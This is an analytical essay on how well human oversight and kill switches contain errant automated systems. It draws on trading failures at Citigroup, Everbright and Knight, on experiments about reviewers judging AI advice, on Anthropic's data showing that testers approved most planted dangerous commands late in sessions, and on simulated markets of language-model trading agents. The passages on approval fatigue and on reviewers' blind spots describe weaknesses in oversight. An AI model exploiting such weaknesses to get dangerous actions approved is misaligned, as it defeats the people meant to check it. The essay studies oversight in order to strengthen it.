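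The order form had one field for the value of the sale and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the program prepared to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

The trader checked the order's value, but a data feed was down and the program had substituted a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked close enough to the expected figure. Other fields showed the correct value, but the trader did not look at them.

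At 8:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, and only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that 65 of the 711 concerned hard blocks, which cancel an order whatever the trader does. The rest concerned soft blocks, which the trader could override all at once without reading the warnings. At two seconds a line, reading them all would have taken about 24 minutes. The one warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom, and because of the missing data it showed only that the value could not be found.

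The trader overrode the soft blocks, then clicked "OK" on a final window that displayed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion.

These windows were the kind of throttle that supporters of human oversight want, because the program waited for a person as long as necessary. But in November 2020 a trader on the same desk had clicked through a valid warning in a similar window, explaining that traders saw it often because of problems with market data and price limits. When most warnings are false alarms, people learn to dismiss them quickly. One line comparing the order with the desk's normal trades would probably have helped more than another 700 warnings.

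Citigroup's automatic controls worked better, though not well enough. The table shows what happened to the 349 orders.

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspended them after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| They could still trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

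The hard blocks cancelled any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. After that, most of the suspensions appear to have come from message-rate limits. This is some of the best evidence that these limits can contain a real mistake, though they did not make anyone at Citigroup aware of it.

The selling began at 8:56:40, and within five minutes European shares outside Britain were more than 4 per cent below their previous close. At 9:07 the trader opened a risk screen for an unrelated reason, to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The screen should have shown a holding worth just over $1 billion, but it showed a short position of $800 million that was growing rapidly. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9:10:30. By then the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and the mistake cost Citigroup $48 million.

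Two monitoring teams had failed to catch it. One was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Staff on that desk saw the market falling, called colleagues and searched the news for an explanation, but did not at first connect the fall with their own firm. The other team's software hid 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later.

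A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the whole sale. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. The London desk got one, with a $4 billion limit, 11 days after the mistake.

### Two seconds at Everbright

On 16 August 2013, a program at Everbright Securities, a large Chinese brokerage, sent unintended buy orders worth 23.4 billion yuan (about $3.8 billion at the time) to the Shanghai Stock Exchange. According to *光大乌龙指*, a column by Ouyang (欧阳), a finance academic at Peking University, a trader was trying to profit from a gap between the price of a fund and the prices of the shares it held. The trader asked a programmer how to resend an order for 24 of those shares, and the programmer demonstrated by pressing the button. A coding error turned the order into one for 24 complete baskets of the fund's shares, each worth about 1 billion yuan.

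Everbright's trader had a limit of 80 million yuan, but the software failed to enforce it. Starting at 11:05:08, the program generated 26,082 orders in two seconds. *Error costs Everbright millions* (Chen, 2013) reports the Chinese regulator's findings that Everbright had used the system for fewer than 15 trading days, had tested it too little, and had never included the department in its internal risk controls.

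The Shanghai index rose nearly 6 per cent in about two minutes. According to Ouyang, the trader saw the trades at 11:07 and rushed to cancel them. Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013) describes a cruder way to stop the system in its title. Trades worth 7.27 billion yuan still went through.

The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16* suggests that this quick reaction did not prevent the other 16 billion yuan of purchases. Every order was of a type that trades immediately at the five best prices and then lapses, so nobody needed to cancel the unfilled part. The exchange also reported that Everbright had not withdrawn any of the orders.

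The exchange's staff identified Everbright's account as the source by 11:06 and called the firm at 11:07. The managers they reached were out of the office or knew too little to explain what had happened. Everbright called back at noon to say its trading system might be at fault, and told the public at 2:19 p.m., more than three hours after the orders.

The exchange had difficulty recognising the problem because each order complied with its rules on price and size. Its surveillance system produced more than 100 alerts a day, and a mistaken purchase of this kind looked much like an intentional one. The exchange said that prices far from the market are fairly easy to recognise as errors, but it often cannot tell whether an unusually large quantity is intentional.

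### Which delay cost the most

In another Citigroup failure, in May 2021, a program handling a client's order began sending about 600 child orders a second. The exchange noticed at 2:27 p.m. Citigroup's technology staff asked the trading desk for approval and cancelled the parent order by 2:45, when the program had sent 1,066,493 child orders. Sending that many at 600 a second takes about 30 minutes, so the fault had probably started about 12 minutes before the exchange noticed it. Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert because a software bug had disabled the control that should have caught duplicate orders.

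| Failure | Noticing | Understanding, deciding and stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | Soon after trading began | Most of 45 minutes |
| Everbright, 2013 | Up to 2 minutes | Too late to matter, since the orders went out in 2 seconds |
| Citigroup, 2021 | About 12 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Citigroup, 2022 | More than 10 minutes | 3½ minutes |

Most of the delay at Knight came from working out what was wrong and deciding what to do. Staff saw the position early but kept looking for the cause while the program traded. A faster kill switch would have helped only if they had been willing to use it before they found the cause. A rule requiring them to disconnect any system that built up an unexplained position above a certain size could have removed the need to find the cause first.

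In the 2022 Citigroup incident, the trader took about three quarters of the total response time to notice a problem. The trader then needed only three and a half minutes to find the mistake and cancel the orders, despite several failed attempts. A perfect kill switch might have saved a minute or two, worth $3.5 million to $7 million at the average rate of loss. An alarm that reached the trader in the first minute could have saved much more.

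Citigroup's mistake also shows that slowing a program can give people time to act. To get better prices, Citigroup had the program spread the orders over the rest of the day, in line with the usual pattern of trading. If it had tried to sell all $189 billion at once, the trader would have had little left to cancel at 9:10. Even so, the worst shock to the market came before anyone at the firm recognised the error.

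Only a severe throttle would have given Everbright's trader time to stop the program. At 300 orders a second, China's present threshold for high-frequency trading, it would have sent all 26,082 orders in 87 seconds, before the trader noticed. At ten a second, it would have sent only about 4 per cent of them by 11:07. But a normal basket of 180 stocks would have taken 18 seconds at that speed, which is probably too slow to profit from a brief gap in prices. Enforcing the 80 million yuan limit would have blocked more than 99 per cent of the mistaken purchase without slowing normal orders.

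### What the rules require

The United States already had a rule meant to prevent failures like Knight's. The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. A broker with access to an exchange must have controls that block orders that would put a customer or the firm itself over a pre-set credit or capital limit. The controls must also block orders that are obviously wrong in price or size or appear to be duplicates. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

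Knight's failure was therefore largely one of compliance. Its staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but did not certify that it complied. In October 2011 Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million after a desk accidentally used test data to quote live prices. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

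Knight Capital paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, by the law firm WilmerHale, lists lessons for other brokers, including the use of controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

The EU's equivalent, known as RTS 6, took effect in January 2018 and goes further on manual intervention. It sets detailed standards for firms that use trading algorithms under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. Britain kept corresponding rules after leaving the EU. In its notice on Citigroup, the FCA summarises the main duties:

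- Firms must have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders.
- Compliance staff must have contact with the people who can cancel those orders.
- Pre-trade controls must cover price, value, volume and the number of messages.
- Firms must monitor their trading in real time for signs of disorder.
- They must test systems before use and assess all of these arrangements every year.

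Citigroup was subject to such rules in 2022, and the two UK regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million. A kill function could not have helped during the ten minutes when nobody at Citigroup knew there was anything to cancel.

A kill switch at the exchange would be most useful when a fault continues after the exchange notices it, as in Citigroup's 2021 failure. If the exchange had cut off the faulty order as soon as it noticed the problem at 2:27, it could have avoided about 650,000 further messages. In the Everbright case in Shanghai, such a switch would have come too late to stop the original orders. Song Yixin, a lawyer quoted by Chen, proposed that exchanges build a mechanism that stops trading immediately when abnormal signals appear. To stop Everbright's orders in time, that mechanism would have had to be automatic.

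### How controls weaken

Automatic limits need upkeep, and the Prudential Regulation Authority describes four years in which Citigroup often neglected it. When markets became volatile in March 2020, staff widened a limit on price moves from 5 to 15 per cent, and they did not review it again until after the mistake in May 2022. The limit suspended only eight orders during that mistake, fewer than it would have at 5 per cent.

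In another part of the business, traders changed the maximum size in an automated pricing system about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. Only 31 of the changes were increases, but nobody was checking which changes were safe.

Citigroup's internal auditors had warned in 2018 that unresolved problems could leave the firm unable to monitor properly when someone activated a kill switch and when trading resumed. In 2020 they tested 31 controls on the desk that later made the $444 billion mistake and judged 61 per cent of them effective. Only three of the 31 were automated. An outside reviewer later found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and had not followed an order through all of them. Following an order through might have exposed the gaps between controls that each worked on their own.

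Firms other than Citigroup also had weak controls. In August 2020 the regulator wrote to the firms it supervised about the industry's lack of progress on controls, and stressed automatic blocks on large trades. In its reply the following March, Citigroup identified weaknesses in all 11 areas the regulator had raised and promised 59 improvements.

### When stopping does harm

A kill switch can also cause losses, especially when the orders it cancels are part of a hedge. The Citigroup trader was selling European shares to hedge a holding of more than $1 billion that the client's trade had left with the bank. If a switch had cancelled the sale and kept the desk from trading, then until the bank could hedge again, it would have lost about $11 million for each 1 per cent fall in the holding's value.

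Citigroup had already lost money in May 2018 because staff responding to a rejected order did not know that it was one of a pair. The bank had planned to buy and sell 3.5 million shares in the same company for a client at the same closing price, so that the two orders would offset each other. Both exceeded the exchange's size limit, which worked as intended and rejected them. Staff saw only the rejected purchase. They split it in two and resubmitted it, and the first part, for 2 million shares, went through with no sale to match it. The price jumped, then fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

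That afternoon Everbright reduced its risk from the shares it had bought by mistake by selling fund shares worth 1.85 billion yuan and selling short 7,130 index futures contracts, according to a regulator's statement in WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe*. Ouyang estimates that, at that day's closing prices, the firm might even have made more than 50 million yuan. Investors who had bought near the peak lost more than 4 per cent.

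The regulator treated the case as insider trading. Cai (2013), in *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright*, reports a fine of 523 million yuan and lifetime market bans for four managers. Colleagues had not told Everbright's board secretary about the error, and the secretary had denied it to reporters at lunchtime. FinanceAsia's *China Everbright Securities shares plunge after fine* adds that the secretary was later fined for giving misleading information. A plan for stopping a program therefore also needs to cover how the firm will reduce its position and whom it must tell first.

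Switching off a system can also hurt the wider market. In May 2010 and August 2015, many firms' systems stopped for good reasons, and buyers disappeared. Switching off everything at Knight would have removed a firm involved in a tenth of US share trading, while SMARS accounted for about 1 per cent. A narrow switch does less harm, but staff have to know which part of the system is faulty to use it. They can use a broad switch with less understanding, but it does more harm if they are wrong.

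Staff can compare the two risks before they have a full explanation. Let *p* be the chance that the program is faulty, *L* the extra loss from letting a faulty program run while they investigate, and *C* the cost of stopping a sound one. Stopping has the lower expected cost when:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose an investigation takes ten minutes and a needless stop costs $5 million. If a fault would lose $10 million a minute, as Knight's did, the loss during the investigation (*L*) would be $100 million, and staff should stop the program once they think the chance of a fault is above about 5 per cent. If a fault would lose only $100,000 a minute, they should wait until the chance is above 83 per cent. Knight's staff could have justified stopping SMARS on a modest suspicion, although their unreliable monitoring screen made it hard to judge how much the firm could lose.

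### Stops that nobody counts

All of these cases became public because something went badly wrong. The Shanghai Stock Exchange notes that mistaken orders happen every day and that only the large ones attract attention. When a limit blocks a mistaken order, or a trader cancels it within seconds, there is usually no loss to investigate and no published account. Hard blocks removed $248 billion from Citigroup's basket, but regulators described them only because other orders got through.

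One of Knight's trading groups already shut down certain strategies automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. The SEC mentions this in a footnote but doesn't say how often the shutdowns had worked. Needless stops are also missing from the public record unless they cause serious disruption. The published cases can therefore show how people fail to stop a program, but not how often they succeed or how often they stop one by mistake.

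Firms could supply the missing figures. European rules already require them to assess their trading controls every year. Regulators could ask them to include every use of a kill switch and every automatic shutdown, with timings and whether the program was later judged faulty. If firms recorded near misses in the same way, researchers could compare how long people took to intervene at firms with different alarms, limits and rules about who may stop a system.

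## Whether extra time improves a reviewer's decision

Other researchers have directly tested how well people judge a machine's work, which market data don't measure. They gave people advice from a machine that was sometimes wrong and varied how long people had to consider it. Slowing an AI agent could give a reviewer more time for each decision, fewer decisions an hour, or time to think before seeing the agent's answer. The evidence of benefit is strongest for thinking before seeing the answer, but slowing an agent does not by itself make a reviewer do that.

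### Early experiments with slow and hurried advice

*A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) compared fast and slow algorithms that advised people on simple visual recognition tasks. People followed good advice more and bad advice somewhat less when the algorithm was slow. In interviews, participants often said they had used the wait to think about the task and about how they and the algorithm had reached their estimates.

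*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. The 199 participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested and explained an answer, but it picked the wrong ingredient on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others either waited 30 seconds for it, gave their own answer first, or had to click a button to see it.

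| Arrangement | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Wait, answer first or click | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the designs that made people think first more than tripled the share of right answers compared with immediate suggestions. People still did much better on those questions with no AI at all. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, but Buçinca and colleagues compared them with immediate suggestions only as a group, so their result doesn't establish that a 30-second wait would have worked on its own.

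Accuracy across all questions hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people's accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 per cent, because they also rejected some good suggestions. The overall effect of making people more independent of a machine is:

change in accuracy = (share wrong × gain when wrong) − (share right × loss when right)

Here accuracy rises by 0.25 × 19 − 0.75 × 5, or about one percentage point. If an AI agent were wrong only 1 per cent of the time and people reacted the same way, their accuracy would fall by almost five points. The slower design would then be worthwhile only if overlooking an error did at least 26 times as much harm as rejecting a sound action, which might be true of an irreversible payment or deletion.

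In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied how long people had to decide when they could already see the AI's answer. In the first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a course, using an AI they were told was 85 per cent accurate. The researchers planted wrong predictions in eight of the 36 cases and made participants spend 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds on each. Participants rejected 48 per cent of the planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. With so few people, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 27 percentage points.

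A larger experiment with 479 people was less encouraging. In two groups, people had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. The table shows how often people were right when the AI was both unsure and wrong.

| Arrangement | Time for these cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI, equal time for every case | About 18 seconds | 36.4% |
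| AI, more time when it was unsure | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 25 seconds | 43.8% |

In Rastogi and colleagues' study, seeing a wrong answer from the AI lowered people's accuracy by about 25 points, and extra time recovered only about one of those points. Showing people that the AI was unsure seems to have helped more, but no group saw the AI's confidence without also getting extra time. Overall accuracy was between 61 and 62 per cent in every condition.

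### Thinking first with a modern chatbot

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied how much time people had and how that time was ordered. They asked 393 people to imagine they were city councillors and write an essay on whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water pollution case. Participants had seven documents and either 10 or 30 minutes, and most groups also had a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments.

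| When the chatbot was available | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

Extra time helped people much more if they started work without the chatbot. Those who used it for the first 10 minutes and then worked alone for 20 gained little, although they had as much time alone as people who used it for the last 10 minutes. With 30 minutes, no two groups' essay scores differed by a statistically significant amount, but the groups did differ significantly in how much they gained from the extra time.

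Working alone first has a drawback when time is short, since people who got the chatbot for only the last third of 10 minutes wrote the worst essays. Participants' ratings of their own thinking barely differed between groups, so asking reviewers whether they had enough time might not reveal a problem. The experiment measured the quality of arguments, not whether people caught a machine's mistakes, but its results fit those of Buçinca and colleagues.

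Two other recent studies suggest that more time makes people rely on AI less, but they don't show that people judge its advice better. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which tested 28 people on pathology images, time pressure raised a measure of reliance on the AI from 0.48 to 0.54. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer were less likely to follow wrong advice, but also less likely to follow correct advice. Participants chose how long to deliberate and may have spent longer on harder cases, which could explain some of the pattern.

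A throttle that delays an agent's actions usually gives the reviewer more time after the agent proposes an action. To give the reviewer time beforehand, an organisation could show them a supplier's invoice and ask how much to pay before revealing the agent's proposed payment. This is practical for payments but much harder for a long piece of software, where working out an independent answer could take as long as writing the software.

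### Whether waiting changes how much people trust the answer

A delay can also change people's opinion of a machine without helping them judge its work. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people, in which participants judged slow predictions to be less accurate when they came from an algorithm and more accurate when they came from a person.

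People may now judge a chatbot's delay more as they would a person's. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot began to reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Participants found the answers less thoughtful when the delay was 2 seconds than when it was longer. The original paper, *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), explains that the same model produced all the answers. *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better*, from Neuroscience News, warns that people who equate slowness with quality may trust slow systems too much.

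Chen and colleagues studied 324,029 conversations on a French government website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Congestion at the companies running the models delayed some answers regardless of their content. Slower answers did not win detectably more votes, but each doubling of the wait in the first exchange made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a follow-up question. Follow-up questions are one way to check an answer, so a delay could reduce scrutiny even though it allows more time for it.

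### Why people miss errors they have time to find

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people write short Python functions using a coding agent whose code contained a planted defect in a third of the tasks. The defective code passed a set of basic checks but failed to meet one of the requirements. The instructions warned that the checks were incomplete, and participants could keep testing until they were satisfied. They fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects.

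Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Finding a defect creates extra work, so this difference does not show that five more minutes would have helped those who missed it. They mostly saw no reason to continue. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

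One reason reviewers check less is that they over-trust systems that are usually right. In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Checking less is reasonable when checks almost never find anything, but it leaves people unprepared for the rare failure.

Attention can also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task whose checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the 11 tasks came from just six people, but they suggest that a visible failure keeps people alert only briefly. A slower agent could make this worse by giving people more time to do something else, such as watching YouTube, which one interviewee did while an agent worked.

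People may also lack the knowledge or information to recognise an error. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent. The success rate ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. Citigroup's trader lacked information in 2022 because the key warning gave no figure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's output can't reliably catch its errors, and that people need to assess what it does while it runs.

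Feedback may be more useful than waiting. Participants fixed 28 per cent of the hidden defects in the first half of the experiment and 51 per cent in the second, after they had seen how their first solutions performed. Practice could also explain some of the improvement.

### Fewer decisions for each reviewer

Engineers who study how many drones or other automated vehicles one operator can supervise use a measure called fan-out:

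fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If each vehicle runs for six minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one operator can handle at most four. The real number is lower, because several vehicles may need help at once and the operator has to work out what each has been doing.

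The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. Slowing four such agents to half speed would raise the neglect time to 12 minutes, and their reviewer would be busy 57 per cent of the time instead of constantly. But the organisation might then give the reviewer seven agents, which would use up all the time gained. Slowing agents therefore reduces a reviewer's workload only if the organisation also limits how much each person reviews, as the Australian framework recommends.

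The best evidence that the number of decisions matters comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask the user for permission before running many commands in its standard mode. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more requests.

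Careless testers may have been more likely to complete 50 requests, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic was also promoting its own product, an automatic check that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a reviewer who is getting tired about more actions can make a system less safe. Anthropic's figures show how this could happen. Late in a long session, a reviewer who is asked about every action would catch about 5 per cent of dangerous commands. Suppose instead that software passes on only a few requests, and the reviewer stays alert enough to catch 17 per cent of the dangerous commands among them. This would be safer if the software passed on more than 29 per cent (5 ÷ 17) of all dangerous commands.

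This supports asking people less often rather than slowing the agent. A slower agent that makes the same 50 requests only spreads them over a longer period. The longer gaps between requests might restore the reviewer's attention or let it wander, but Anthropic did not test this by varying the agent's speed.

### What approval rates reveal

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave a figure of 93 per cent and said that constant requests lead to "approval fatigue". But users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents.

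Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* uses millions of interactions to show how users change with experience. A summary on jc-aiwiki gives the main figures.

| Behaviour | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent act without asking for approval | About 20% of sessions | Over 40% of sessions |
| Interrupt the agent while it is working | 5% of turns | About 9% of turns |

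The median turn, meaning the work an agent does between one message from the user and the next, lasts about 45 seconds. Experienced users may interrupt more because they are replacing step-by-step approval with watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. Other possible reasons are that they set harder tasks, or that interrupting is the only way to stop an agent that no longer asks for approval. The figures do not measure how often an interruption prevented a mistake.

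A high approval rate alone does not prove careless review, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are dangerous. A careful reviewer refuses nine of the ten, along with 21 safe requests that would waste time. A careless reviewer refuses 30 safe requests and approves all ten dangerous ones. Both approve 97 per cent of requests.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that some also supervise agents by setting limits in advance, following the work as it happens or reviewing the result afterwards. A programmer who can easily undo a change may sensibly approve it at a glance. The same study warns that repeated approval can reflect fatigue instead of preference. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attackers to create approval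 fatigue deliberately.

The planted commands are much stronger evidence of careless review than the approval rate, because nobody had a good reason to approve them. But the testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to protect.

Anthropic responded to these results by taking people out of most routine approvals rather than slowing the agent. In August 2026, it made the automatic check the default for many users, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

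### An experiment that would settle the matter

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to supervise fast or slow agents and counted the errors each group caught. An experiment that did so could use four groups to separate the possible benefits of slowing.

| Group | Requests an hour | Time to decide | When the reviewer sees the proposed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30 | 2 minutes | At once |
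| Spaced | 12 | 2 minutes, then a 3-minute break | At once |
| Slow | 12 | 5 minutes | At once |
| Think first | 12 | 5 minutes | After 2 minutes with the task and its background |

If the spaced group caught more errors than the fast group, the reason would be that its reviewers made fewer decisions an hour. If the slow group did better than the spaced group, that would show that people benefit from having longer to decide. Comparing the slow and think-first groups would test whether it helps to think before seeing the agent's proposal.

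The main outcome should be the share of planted errors that reviewers stop before they take effect. Counting errors per hour would make a slow agent look better just because it does less. The researchers should also report the share of sound actions that reviewers reject, since a reviewer who rejects everything will stop every error.

Each person should review the same number of requests, perhaps 60, with the planted error placed at random. The session would take two hours at the fast pace and five at the others, long enough for attention to fade. This design would also prevent careless people from being overrepresented among those who see an error late. Some errors should be obvious on the screen and others should require checking, because extra time might help only with the second kind.

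If 13.6 per cent of the fast group caught a planted error, the experiment would need about 530 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 20 per cent in the slowed group. Anthropic's study had roughly enough people for two such groups. Planting several errors per person would reduce the number needed, but finding one error could make people more alert to the next.

An AI company could run a cheaper test on existing records by using the approach of Chen and colleagues. Congestion sometimes slows coding agents for reasons unrelated to their task, so the company could compare how often users refused commands at slow and fast times, including only commands that an automatic check rates as dangerous. The check would misclassify some commands, but the reviewers would be real users with their own work at stake.

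## Whether the trading evidence carries over to AI agents

Most of the trading evidence comes from programs that follow fixed rules. An AI agent built on a large language model reads news, interprets it and chooses what to do, so it may respond differently to delays and halts. In the most direct test so far, a simulated stock market with several hundred such agents, slower agents did much less damage, although nobody was supervising them.

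### A simulated market of AI traders

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, first measured how three language models trade by showing each model 108 market snapshots, three times each. Every snapshot described a holding of 300 shares, recent prices, and the profit or loss so far. Half also included an unsourced headline saying the company was under investigation.

The models reacted differently to prices alone. When a share had dropped 6 per cent in five minutes and the holding had already lost money, DeepSeek's model sold in 89 per cent of cases. Google's Gemini model sold after some falls and bought after others, and OpenAI's model never traded without a headline. With the headline, the DeepSeek and Gemini models always sold and OpenAI's sold in 77 per cent of cases, nearly always the whole holding.

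Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in one stock worth $100 a share. Each agent held 300 shares. Every 240 seconds, about as long as one published AI trading system takes to reach a decision, each agent decided whether to buy, sell or hold, with probabilities taken from one of the three models. The market also contained value traders, who bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price fell below $100.

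In one set of runs, an outside seller sold 220,000 shares over five minutes, which on its own pushed the price down 9.2 per cent, about as far as in the May 2010 crash. In another set, a sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes pushed it down 2.6 per cent. The table shows how much further the price fell when 400 agents based on DeepSeek's model were also trading.

| How often each agent decides | Deepest fall, smaller sale | Deepest fall, larger sale |
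|---|---|---|
| No agents | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Every 240 seconds | 6.6% | 17.3% |
| Every 120 seconds | 13.6% | 24.6% |
| Every 60 seconds | 24.2% | 35.9% |

### Why slower agents did less damage

The value traders explain most of this pattern. During a steady sale, the price stops falling once they buy as fast as everyone else sells:

fall in dollars = shares sold per second / 80

The larger sale averages 733 shares a second, which gives a price fall of $9.17, the same as in the simulation. If all 400 agents sold their 300 shares each evenly over 240 seconds while that sale continued, they would add 500 shares a second and increase the fall to about $15. If they sold over 60 seconds instead, they would add 2,000 shares a second and increase it to about $34. Both estimates are slightly below the simulated falls, probably because real orders arrive in bursts and the simulated market becomes less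 liquid as it becomes more volatile.

Slowing the agents therefore helps mainly by spreading out their sales. Wang and Saxena found the same effect when agents took different lengths of time to decide. With 400 agents on a 240-second cycle, a false headline caused a fall of at least 5 per cent in every run. When each agent had its own cycle of between 60 and 600 seconds, that happened in only 13 per cent of runs. These agents were also slower on average, at 330 seconds, so the variety may not explain the whole difference. With 600 agents on varied cycles, the market still crashed in 97 per cent of runs.

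Splitting each sale into smaller orders had a similar effect. With 200 agents, the market crashed in about 90 per cent of runs when each agent placed a single order, in about 15 per cent when each placed two smaller orders, and in none when each placed four. With 400 agents, it crashed in every run, even with four orders each.

The simulation has no human supervisor to notice the fall, investigate it or decide whether to stop an agent, so the results show that slower agents give buyers more time, but not whether people oversee those agents better. The results also can't show whether AI traders would rush to sell before a halt, because the snapshots did not mention halts.

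The number of agents needed for a crash depends on the size of the market. The simulated share is thinly traded, since a $12 million sale moves its price by 2.6 per cent. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. That is about 1 per cent of the AI trading accounts that the US broker Robinhood had reported by September 2026, although those accounts do not all trade the same share or use the same model.

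Using measured probabilities instead of live decisions seems to have made little difference. When Wang and Saxena had OpenAI's model decide separately for each of 200 agents, the market crashed in nine runs out of ten, the same as with the measured probabilities.

### Automatic stops, including one that caused collapses

Wang and Saxena also tested automatic controls that work without input from the language model. One froze all the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price fell unusually far within a minute. Another combined a 300-share cap on each holding with a loss limit, which stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3 per cent. They compared these controls with a simplified version of Limit Up-Limit Down, the mechanism US exchanges use to pause trading in a single stock.

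| Control, with 400 agents based on DeepSeek's model | Deepest fall after a false headline | Deepest fall in the larger sale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Holding cap and loss limit | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Freeze, holding cap and loss limit | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause never started in the 300 runs with a false headline. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, and the five-minute average price at the centre of the band fell along with the market. The real rule updates that average only after it has moved by at least 1 per cent, so its band would lag slightly further behind the market and might trigger pauses a little more often. In the larger, faster sale, the exchange paused trading about twice per run, which prevented just over half of the extra fall.

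The freeze and the loss limit each removed all of the extra fall in the larger sale. The loss limit was less effective against the headline because agents sold before they had lost anything.

When the loss limit sold an agent's holding instead of halting the agent, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales pushed other agents past their own 3 per cent limits, and those agents' sales pushed still more past theirs, much as stop orders can trigger one another. The freeze could not prevent this because the forced sales bypassed it.

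Halting the agents did not leave their owners stuck with a losing investment, even when the bad news was true. In runs where the share's real value dropped 8 per cent, unrestricted agents pushed the price roughly 10 per cent below the new value. Their owners ended up 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. With the freeze and loss limit in place, the price settled within 0.1 per cent of the new value.

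The freeze also stopped sound trading. In an hour with no shock, it halted the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents, which trade more, 2.4 times. Each halt lasted ten minutes, so the Gemini agents spent up to 24 minutes of a normal hour frozen. A looser trigger reduced the averages to 0.2 and 1.5 halts an hour. Combined with the loss limit, it still kept each fall within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents.

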